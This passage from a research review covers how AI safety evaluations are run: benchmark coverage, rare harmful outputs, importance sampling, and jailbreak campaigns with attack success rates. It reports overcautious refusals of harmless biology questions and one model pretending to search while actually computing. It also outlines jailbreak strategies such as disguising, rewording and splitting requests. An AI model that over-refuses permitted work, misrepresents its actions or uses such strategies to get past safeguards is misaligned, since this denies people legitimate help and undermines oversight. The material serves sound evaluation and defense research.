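The representative sample was much less accurate at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. In the worst case, Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies the model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, and the actual rate was 35.2. They trace most of this error to differences between the simulated and live systems, and much less to changes in what users asked.

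Their sample of OpenAI's traffic also leaves out business customers, developers who connect to the models through their own software, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Someone planning an attack has an obvious reason to use a temporary chat or refuse that permission. Even a large sample can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would have only about a 10 percent chance of including. For such risks they recommend keeping the stress tests, and suggest that future simulations could oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling.

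Outside researchers can't access these logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for data that old. But the errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehavior connected with tools and longer tasks than for the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3 percent were just a single greeting.

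### Public benchmarks and real traffic

Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. The comparison used two measures of similarity, each with a score of 1 for a perfect match. One counts shared words, giving more weight to unusual ones, and the other uses a neural network to compare meanings. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to real queries, with average scores of 0.18 and 0.19 against each other and 0.057 and 0.055 against real queries.

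This is good evidence that the benchmarks cover a narrow range, but weaker evidence that they are unusually far from real traffic. Real queries cover everything from tax returns to poetry, so they may differ from each other as much as they differ from the benchmark prompts, and Kaur doesn't report how much they do. On two other measures, which compare whole collections of prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as they are from real traffic. Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks can't be combined to approximate real use, which seems right. The distance between them also means that if a model produces no harmful outputs on one, that is weak evidence that it will produce none on the other.

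The main limit of the comparison is that it uses ordinary traffic rather than real attacks. A list of harmful requests should differ from what most people ask, and it might still closely resemble what attackers send. Kaur makes no claim about whether it does, because checking would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. It would be hard to publish, since others could copy the attacks, and attackers would change their methods as developers blocked the old ones.

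### What a broad test has to cover

Requests for the same dangerous help can differ in at least eight ways:

- the hazard they concern, such as a particular kind of pathogen or software
- the step of the attacker's plan, from acquiring materials to using them
- the user's skill and stated purpose
- the wording
- the language
- the length of the conversation
- the tools available to the model
- whether the user asks for everything at once or in parts that each look innocent

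If each of these had five options, there would be 390,625 combinations. Showing that the harm rate is below 0.5 percent for each combination would take about 234 million prompts. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to cover, ideally using a threat model. Studies from 2026 suggest that this choice can change the result considerably.

BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, is one of the more careful attempts at breadth. Fifteen specialists wrote the prompts and graded them by danger (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). The most dangerous 249 are requests for information that could contribute to a catastrophe, and the paper recommends that models refuse them to everyone except vetted safety testers. Another 149 concern research with both beneficial and harmful uses, which verified scientists should be able to ask about. The remaining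 144 are harmless, though some come close to the boundary, and models should answer all of them. The prompts cover many kinds of biological agent, represent users from novices to experts, and range from blunt to indirect. A model therefore can't do well just by refusing every prompt that contains an alarming word.

Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. On the 398 prompts in the two dangerous groups, refusal rates ranged from 5.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused almost a quarter of the harmless prompts, while most models answered more than 98 percent of them. A reply counted as an answer if it contained the substance of what the user had asked for, even if it was incorrect, so the scores measure only how readily a model answers.

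Refusal rates depended heavily on the hazard topic. The four models with the highest refusal rates each refused more than 94 percent of the dangerous prompts, but 42 to 45 percent of their failures came from a single theme, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety reasons. These models answered up to 83 percent of the prompts in that theme, and most of the 52 models answered all of them. An average refusal rate of 94 percent therefore doesn't show that a model would refuse an attacker whose plan depends on that theme. If the specialists had left out this theme, all four models would have looked considerably safer than they are.

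BioTIER is broad, but it isn't a representative sample of attacks, and Marshall and colleagues don't present it as one. The number of prompts on each theme depends on what the specialists chose to write, so a refusal rate of 96.4 percent doesn't mean a real attacker would be refused that often. The attacker could also choose a different model, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts at least some of the time.

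The range of danger in the prompts also matters, because a test made up only of dangerous prompts can't distinguish a model that recognizes danger from one that refuses most biology questions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 groups of three biology prompts that keep the task the same and change only how dangerous it is. Turner (2026) reports in the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* that the study's refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent across 19 models, and that the model best at distinguishing the levels of danger ranked seventh by refusal rate.

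Which models look cautious also depends on how practical the questions are. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. The gap between developers would therefore look different in a test made up mostly of conceptual questions than in one made up of requests for laboratory procedures.

Whether an AI agent refuses a task can depend more on the wording than on the hazard. In *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, LatchBio tested agents on 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks with a concealed biological hazard. Nearly every agent refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The routine tasks contained more alarming words, such as "pathogen", which the specialists who wrote the hazardous tasks had avoided. LatchBio also cites a correlation of 0.91 between agents'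 refusal rates on the two sets as a sign that they were reacting to the surface text. That is weaker evidence, because the same correlation would appear if some agents were more cautious than others about everything.

Even the formatting of a prompt can change the result. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* reports that one small open model refused 65 of 75 prompts in one format and none when the same questions were put in another. This result comes from a weekend hackathon project and may not apply to larger models, so it is only a reason for testers to check formatting.

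BioTIER covers only some of these dimensions. Each test is a single message to a model without tools, and Marshall and colleagues warn that a model with a high score might still fail in another language, over a longer conversation or against attempts to bypass its safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists other languages and such attempts among the planned additions to the benchmark. Kaur cites published attacks that succeeded by changing the language or tense of a request or by putting it into a role-play.

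Splitting a request into innocent-looking parts is a problem for the judge as well as for the prompt set. Each reply may be acceptable on its own, so a judge who scores replies one at a time will find nothing dangerous even if the user ends up with everything needed for an attack. To detect this, the judge has to assess all the replies together against the complete task. An attacker may also send different parts to different models. In the BioTIER results, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 together answered more of the dangerous prompts than GPT-5.5 alone, which a test of one model at a time would miss.

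The same prompts can also give different results a few weeks later, because developers change the safeguards around a model after release. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again on July 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent and Grok 4.20's from 80.2 to 68.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95 percent. A published score therefore reflects the safeguards in place when the model was tested, and comparing scores from different months can rank models in the wrong order.

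NTI, a security nonprofit with a working group on biological evaluations, notes that a result also depends on the tools, settings and safeguards used with the model (NTI, 2026). Scores are therefore hard to compare when developers use their own prompts and setups. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* similarly finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

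### Prompts that leak into training

Developers can train a model on a public set of test prompts, either deliberately or because the training data includes web pages that contain the prompts. A model that has learned to refuse the 520 requests in AdvBench will pass that test whether or not it would refuse anything else. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is then close to 1, so it is almost no evidence of safety. A leaked test measures only what Kaur calls "behavioral safety", which is refusing particular formulations, and not "structural safety", which is avoiding the harm however someone asks for it.

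The usual remedy is a held-out set, a group of prompts that the testers keep secret. Suppose a model gives no harmful replies to 520 public prompts but gives harmful replies to 6 of 120 held-out prompts, or 5 percent. If its true rate were 5 percent on both sets, the chance of it giving no harmful replies to the public prompts would be less than one in 100 billion. Either the model has learned the public prompts or the held-out ones are harder. Testers can rule out the second explanation by writing all the prompts together and choosing at random which to keep secret.

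SecureBio gives developers and vetted researchers access to BioTIER on request. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that developers could use this access to train models to do well on the test, and they have a held-out set that could reveal such training.

A held-out set has to be large if testers want to use it for more than detecting leaks. If a model produces no harmful outputs on 120 secret prompts, the result shows only that its harm rate is below 2.5 percent. Readers also can't check whether secret prompts are broad or well written, so Kaur proposes that independent bodies maintain held-out sets under controlled access. These bodies would have to replace the prompts regularly, because testing a model on its developer's servers sends the prompts to the developer. Even without seeing the prompts, a developer who adjusts a model after every test will gradually fit it to the set.

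Held-out prompts can't make up for missing topics. If the same specialists write both the held-out prompts and the other prompts, they will probably overlook the same kinds of request in each set, and a model can pass both while answering every request of those kinds.

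## Asking the same question many times: rare outputs at the scale of real use

Safety benchmarks usually sample one reply to each prompt, or a handful at most. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a single sampled reply to it contains the dangerous output. When that probability is small, one sample will usually miss the dangerous output, and the tester will record that the model handles the prompt safely.

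The harm rate of a whole test is the average of its prompts' elicitation probabilities, and very different models can have the same average. One model might give a dangerous reply to each of 1,000 prompts 0.1 percent of the time, while another always gives one to a single prompt and never to the other 999. Both have a harm rate of 0.1 percent, and a test with one reply per prompt will find about one dangerous reply from each. The second model's developer can find the bad prompt and fix the problem. The first model has no single bad prompt to find, but anyone who sends it any of the prompts 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one dangerous reply.

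### How small probabilities add up

Suppose a request has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a dangerous output, and users send it a million times. The expected number of dangerous outputs is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. The other 37 percent of the time there are none, but the average is still one because some runs of a million requests produce more than one. After three million requests, the chance of at least one rises to 95 percent. A tester who sampled the same request 1,000 times before release would have had a 99.9 percent chance of seeing no dangerous outputs.

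Only requests that could produce the dangerous output count toward the total. A chatbot may answer a billion messages a day, but if one message in 10,000 makes such a request, users send it 100,000 times a day. At a rate of one dangerous output per million requests, that produces one every ten days on average. A chatbot's total traffic therefore overstates the exposure to any particular rare failure, unless the failure can happen in any conversation.

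### Ten thousand replies to each question

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five small open models. None of the queries used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards). For each query, they generated one reply at temperature zero, then 10,000 at temperature 1. The table shows the share of queries that got at least one harmful reply.

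| Model | One reply per query | 10,000 replies per query |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful reply to one query out of 313 in the single-reply test and to 56 in the test with many replies per query. The temperature also changed, so the number of replies may not explain the whole difference, but the share of queries with a harmful reply rose steadily as the number of replies grew. The ranking of the models also changed, as Llama-3.1-8B looked slightly safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but less safe after 1,000 replies per query.

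The table counts queries, so a query that got one harmful reply in 10,000 counts the same as a query that got 5,000. It also covers many kinds of misconduct, including posting fake bad reviews of a rival bar. A model that occasionally helps with that may never help with a weapon.

Luo and Gowda (2026) concluded in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* that about three replies per prompt reveal most of the harmful behavior a tester could observe in practice. But they stopped at five replies. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000, five replies have a 0.5 percent chance of including a harmful one, so their results level off before failures this rare are likely to appear. Sampling three replies is better than sampling one and takes little extra compute, but testers can't conclude from three replies that rare failures are absent.

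### A judge that is wrong once in 10,000

Nobody can read three million replies per model, so Angell and colleagues used a judge, a small language model trained to score replies from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.25. They counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. One reply that scored 0.75 warned that fake passports are illegal, then gave general steps for making one. Whether that reply was dangerous or too vague to help depends on what the steps were.

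The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way as harmful replies. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless replies to a query. A model that never wrote anything harmful would then appear to fail on 63 percent of queries, which is very close to the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. An error rate too small to notice in an ordinary benchmark could therefore produce most of the results in the table.

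The result for Olmo-3-7B is some evidence against this explanation. If the judge wrongly flagged each harmless reply with the same probability f, false flags alone would affect a share 1 − (1 − f)^10,000 of queries. That share can't be much above Olmo's 17.9 percent, so f can't be much above 2 in 100,000. If the same limit applied to Llama-3.1-8B, about 68 percent of queries would still have a genuinely harmful reply, compared with the 74.0 percent measured.

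But the judge's error rate may differ between models. A model that explains its refusals at length, or discusses the topic before declining, gives the judge more chances to make a mistake than one that refuses in a single sentence. The errors may also cluster on a few queries. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges are fallible, but they report neither a false-flag rate nor a human check of the flagged replies. Repeated sampling very plausibly turns up more harmful replies, since a model that samples its words at random should sometimes begin its reply differently, but the exact percentages are less certain.

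Checking the flagged replies by hand would have taken fairly little work. At one false flag in 10,000, the 3.13 million replies from one model would contain about 313 false flags, and a person could read that many in a few days. The check matters more when true harm is rarer. If one reply in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000, there will be about 100 false flags for every real one, and the estimated probability of harm will be about 100 times too high. Subtracting the expected number of false flags solves the problem only if the tester knows the error rate very precisely. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million harmless replies without a single false flag. The next section covers how testers validate judges in general.

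### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 replies to every query is expensive, and even that many will usually miss an elicitation probability of one in a million. Importance sampling reduces the cost by using replies from a more harmful substitute model. For k such replies, the corrected estimate is:

estimated probability = (1/k) × sum of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the tested model would write reply x, q(x) is the probability that the substitute model would write it, and h(x) is 1 if the judge calls the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tested model gives a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the substitute gives it half the time. Of 500 replies from the substitute, about 250 will be harmful. Each counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so they add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the tested model's actual rate. If the 500 replies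 came from the tested model instead, there would be a 95 percent chance that none were harmful.

Angell and colleagues made their substitutes by partly suppressing an internal signal associated with refusal. They also blended each substitute with the original model, or had it write only the first part of a reply before the original took over. This works because the first few words largely determine whether a model refuses, and the original model may well continue a reply that already begins with "Sure".

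The substitute has to stay close to the original because it might otherwise rarely produce some of the kinds of harmful reply that the original does. Suppose half of the tested model's rare harmful replies are lists and half are stories, but the substitute writes a harmful list half the time and a harmful story only once in 100,000 replies. A sample of 500 will almost certainly contain no stories, so the estimate will be about half the true value. If a sample does contain a story, it will be weighted so heavily that the estimate will be about 100 times too high. The method is correct on average, but a tester who runs it once will usually get an underestimate.

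Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and that 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also report much smaller estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, but their direct samples of 10,000 replies were far too small to check these. Both methods used the same judge, so comparing their results can't reveal the judge's mistakes.

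The method grew out of earlier work on much simpler models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied models with one to four layers at temperature zero, so all the randomness came from the input. They estimated how often a random input would make the model produce a particular token, using tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model and checked the estimates against 4.3 billion random inputs. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Extrapolating from the model's internal values, which doesn't require finding an input that produces the token, was less accurate but still beat ordinary sampling.

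Methods that don't have to find an example have an advantage when examples are very rare. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens because its search never found an input that produced them, which makes the estimate only a null result. They also found that the best method depends on whether overestimating or underestimating is worse. A method that tends to overestimate is a reasonable choice for a catastrophic risk, but a poor one if false alarms would do serious harm.

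Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that the approach of Angell and colleagues needs some harmful replies to start with, which may be hard to get if they are rare. Their own method needs no such examples, because it adjusts the model's weights to make the rare output more likely. They checked it on two small models against more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events on the smaller model, 95 percent of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. However, the events in the most easily verified group were appearances of particular tokens, and a probability of one in a billion is much harder to check when only an expert can recognize the output.

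These methods need access to the model's internal workings or to the probabilities it assigns to words, so they are mainly useful to developers and people who study open models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the replies, so the researchers could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method breaks a rare event into steps. If one prompt in ten gets a long reply, one in ten of those gets a very long one, and one in ten of those gets an enormous one, then enormous replies have a probability of one in 1,000, and the tester never has to measure anything rarer than one in ten. This suits reply length, which the researchers measured on the two commercial models, because length comes in degrees. It suits dangerous help less well, because a refusal gives little indication of how close the model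 came to giving that help. The researchers also generated the prompts artificially, and they warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in real use.

### Innocent rewording

An elicitation probability applies only to one exact wording of a query. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to get past any safeguard. The probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. When Phi-4 was asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability was about one in a million. It was 19 percent when the question asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread".

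Direct sampling supports the general finding. When Llama-3.1-8B replied to each query 100 times, 11 percent of queries got a harmful reply with the original wording and 61 percent did with the wording that had the highest estimate. But some rewordings made the request more innocent. For example, a user who wanted to "trick" a shop into giving a refund became one who wanted to dispute a charge legally. In such cases a helpful answer may be the right one, and the change in probability partly reflects a change in the request.

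Testers who can sample only a fixed number of replies should therefore spread them over several wordings. Ten thousand replies to the original xenophobia question would probably contain nothing harmful. If the tester instead sampled 400 replies to each of 25 wordings, the worst wording alone would produce about 76 harmful replies. An attacker who is refused also has good reason to reword the request, so a low probability of harmful replies to one wording is weak evidence that the model is safe.

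### Forecasting from a few hundred queries

Users will send many more wordings than any tester can try, so Jones and colleagues looked for a way to predict the worst of them. They measured the elicitation probabilities of a small set of queries and tried to estimate the highest probability in a set 100 times bigger. A line extrapolated through probabilities can go above 1, so they converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which has no upper limit. A probability of one in a million scores −2.6, and a probability of 50 percent scores 0.37.

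The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the share of values above a high threshold falls off in a regular way. In this case, if S is the share of queries with a score above Q, then for high scores ln S is roughly a straight line:

ln S = aQ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one query in n will exceed, set S to 1/n. Since ln(1/n) is −ln n, this gives −ln n = aQ + b, and therefore:

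Q = −(ln n + b) / a

This appears in the paper as −(ln n − b)/a, with the wrong sign before b. An example shows that this can't be right. Suppose the top one in 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, and the top one in 1,000 has a probability of one in 1,000. The line through these two points has slope a = −4.51 and intercept b = −15.62. For the top one in 100,000 queries, the correct formula gives a score of −0.91, or a probability of about 8 percent. The printed formula gives 99.8 percent, and it gives about 99 percent for the top one in 100, where the measured probability was one in 100,000. The forecasts in the paper were far more accurate than that, so the mistake is presumably only in the printed formula.

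To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and put them to several Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72 percent were within a factor of ten, and 34 percent were underestimates. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the true value 72 percent of the time.

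The forecasts that missed seem to have been far off. The average error over all test sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average, and a developer can't tell in advance whether its own forecast will be one of them.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, because researchers can calculate that without sampling any replies. A model can give the same information in many other sentences, so the probability that it gives the information at all may be far higher. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and counted those that contained a relevant keyword. These forecasts were typically off by a factor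 of only about 1.5. However, they went no further than 10,000 queries, and a reply can contain the keyword without giving instructions that would work.

The method also assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Suppose one real query in 5,000 uses a trick that works on the model. A test of 900 queries has an 84 percent chance of including no such query, while 90,000 real queries will include about 18. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores will all come from queries without the trick, and the line through them will probably give too low a forecast. Attackers who adapt make this problem worse because they switch to whatever tricks work, and Jones and colleagues state that they didn't study such attackers.

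Angell and colleagues combined their own estimates with a similar forecast and report accurate predictions for unseen queries. They randomly chose 30 percent of the 7,725 rewordings to make the forecast and used the other 70 percent to check it. If they split individual rewordings, as their description suggests, nearly every question used in the check also had a rewording among those used to make the forecast. The check would then be a good test of forecasts for new wordings but a weak test of forecasts for new questions.

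### When rarity protects

A dangerous output that appears once in 10,000 replies may be useless to someone who can't recognize it. If the other 9,999 replies are refusals, it is easy to find. But if 9,000 are refusals, 999 describe methods that don't work, and one describes a method that does, a novice who can't tell the methods apart has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing the right one. The public's protection here depends on the number of convincing wrong answers for each correct one. Refusals hardly matter, since anyone can discard them.

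This protection depends on how hard it is to check an answer. A program can run 1,000 pieces of attack code against a copy of the target and keep the one that works, so in computing a rare success may be almost as useful as a common one. Testing 1,000 laboratory procedures would take years, use up materials and probably attract attention. An expert may be able to reject most of them by reading, but experts need the model's help less.

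Checking matters even more if the plan has several stages. Suppose an attacker needs ten correct answers and the model gives each one once in 1,000 tries. An attacker who can recognize each correct answer can collect all ten in about 10,000 tries. But if the attacker can only test the complete plan, all ten answers must be correct at once, and the chance of that is one in 10^30 for each attempt.

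Developers can also make repetition difficult. If a company closes an account after 100 dangerous requests and the elicitation probability is one in 10,000, an attacker has about a 1 percent chance of success per account and would need about 70 accounts for an even chance. Closing accounts doesn't help with models that people run on their own computers, because nobody is counting the requests.

None of these obstacles applies when the output is an action. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a company's database. The harm occurs as soon as the agent acts, whether or not anyone wanted or recognized it. The expected number of failures is therefore what matters for agents, and a probability of one in a billion per task still means about one failure for every billion tasks.

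## Adversarial campaigns and attack success rates

People who are refused dangerous help will usually try another approach. Testers imitate this with campaigns in which experts, crowds or other models attack a system's safeguards for hours or weeks. A campaign can produce a list of faults, the time it took to find them, or an attack success rate. All three depend on how the testers set up the campaign as well as on the model.

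### How a campaign runs

The organizers write a threat model and a brief listing the outputs the testers should try to get. They also decide how much access the testers have, how much time or money the testers can spend, when testing stops, who judges the replies, and what to publish.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that the research organization FAR.AI ran against four leading models in July 2026. The testers used 72 harmful requests for each of five kinds of attack, seeking practical help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. They imitated an attacker who knows publicly available methods but doesn't adapt them to the model's replies. They had a software developer's access, which gives more control over what the model receives than an ordinary chatbot user has.

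The testers could combine 67 building blocks for attacks in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Each combination first had to work on at least half of 8 requests of one kind, then on half of 24 others, and finally on three-quarters of all 72. Combinations that passed all three rounds counted as universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across a range of harmful requests.

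| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Against Grok 4.5, 6 percent of the random combinations worked, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2 and 46 percent. Both searches used the same models, requests and judge, so the difference comes from the choice of attacks. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the testers chose their attacks.

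The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. By the rule of three, if 1,000 randomly chosen combinations all fail, fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work. Out of 100 million combinations, 300,000 could still work, and an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues call their test a minimum standard for this reason. It can identify models with weak safeguards, but a model that passes may still fail against attackers who adapt.

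### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are between quantities that don't match. They begin by defining a threat model with three parts:

- a success criterion, which determines whether a given reply to a given request counts as a success
- a distribution of goals, which describes what attackers ask for and how often
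- conditions, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints

Together these define the probability that an attack succeeds. The rate that a red team measures is only an estimate of that probability.

Attack success rates can be compared if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this requirement, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate estimates its own probability well. This requires test requests that resemble the attackers' goals and a judge that applies the success criterion correctly.

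One well-known study compared two attack methods without giving them the same number of attempts. It reported that one method succeeded on 89 percent of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model, and the other on 31 percent. But the first method was scored on the most harmful of 392 replies to each request, while the second was scored on a single reply. With 392 attempts, even a method that works 1 percent of the time will succeed at least once on 98 percent of requests. The two figures therefore don't show which method is better.

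Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of this study on two Llama 2 models. They used 100 harmful requests and generated 49 replies to each request under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20 percent under nearly all the settings. But the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply among the 49 rose sharply as the settings made replies more random.

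Under the more random settings, many requests that had practically no chance of getting a harmful reply gained a small chance, while others became less likely to get one. The average chance barely changed, but the small chances added up over 49 replies.

The researchers then gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 plain requests from another study, without any jailbreak, and sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature. For 83 percent of the requests, the judge flagged at least one reply as harmful. The original study had reported 31 percent with a single reply per plain request. That study's best attack method, which also had about 50 attempts, reached 88 percent, and most of its other methods stayed below 60 percent. Much of the apparent success of elaborate attacks may therefore come from repetition. The researchers recommend comparing any new attack with the same number of plain attempts.

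The 83 percent figure may be too high, because a judge's false alarms also add up over 50 replies. The researchers assumed a perfect judge for this part of their argument, and the judge they used was not identical to the original study's.

Many of the 160 "harmful" requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers found that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were fine. A high attack success rate on requests like these is not evidence that a model is dangerous.

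### Who decides that an attack succeeded

The simplest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is a keyword rule, which might count any reply without a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a success. This rule wrongly counts a refusal in unusual words as a success, and a reply that apologizes and then helps as a failure. A language model can read the whole reply but may misjudge whether the chemistry is right. Specialists can check that, though not for tens of thousands of replies.

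Every judge makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless reply that the judge flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. If t is the share of harmful replies the judge catches and f is the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags, then on average:

measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

In the FAR.AI campaign, a reply counted as a success only if it passed automated scoring for compliance, relevance and harmful content. Timm and colleagues compared these verdicts with human labels on 600 attempts and found 89.0 percent agreement. The automated judge wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of harmless replies and missed 23.6 percent of harmful ones. At these error rates, it would report a true attack success rate of 50 percent as 39 percent, and a true rate of 1 percent as 3 percent. The agreement figure alone doesn't show that the judge makes weak safeguards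 look stronger than they are and very strong ones look weaker.

These errors also affect the count of universal jailbreaks. The judge missed 33 percent of the harmful replies about biology. If it missed them evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67 percent, below the 75 percent needed to count as universal. It can't have missed them quite evenly, because ten of the expert's combinations counted as universal jailbreaks for biology in an earlier model, Grok 4.3. The expert found none for biology in Grok 4.5, but this is weaker evidence than it would be with a better judge.

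A comparison of two models can be unfair even when the same judge scores both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge classifies about 80 percent of each system's replies correctly. The measured failure rates are still 60 and 46 percent, because the judge's errors are mostly false positives on one system and false negatives on the other. Similarly, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of replying safely for harmful help. The researchers recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack method. FAR.AI reports them by model and by type of hazard.

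The human labels have limits too. Two FAR.AI annotators independently labeled a fifth of the 600 attempts. Their agreement score was 0.80, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.32 for the raters in the 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues. But the annotators were red-teamers, not chemists or biologists, and they counted a reply as a success if it was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, whether or not an expert would have found it correct. The automated judge's checklists of harmful content came from another language model's answers. A detailed, confident procedure could therefore count as a success even if it was wrong.

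When a model answers a dangerous request, its safeguards have failed, but an alarming answer can still be useless if it omits a crucial step, gets a quantity wrong or assumes skills the reader doesn't have. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, similarly cautions in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that compliance in its own tests may not indicate risk, because it doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. But AISI also reports that its jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

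Specialists can judge the accuracy of chatbot answers better than red-teamers can, but companies may still dispute what the specialists' findings mean. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts described detailed and disturbing answers from several chatbots. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman said one chatbot answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and didn't enable real harm. Both accounts could be accurate, and the transcripts alone can't show how much the answers add to public information.

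### Harmless replies to requests the model misunderstood

Some attacks disguise a request, for example by encoding it or translating it into an obscure language. A harmless reply may then mean only that the model didn't understand the request. *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both the attack success rate and the share of replies in which the model identified the task and treated it as the one to answer.

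Six models received 105 harmful tasks, first in plain English and then in several disguises. In plain English, the models understood at least 97 percent of the tasks and gave harmful help with less than 3 percent. Two of the disguises had the same attack success rate against GPT-4o, 2.9 percent, or three tasks out of 105. But GPT-4o understood 101 of the tasks under one disguise and only 16 under the other.

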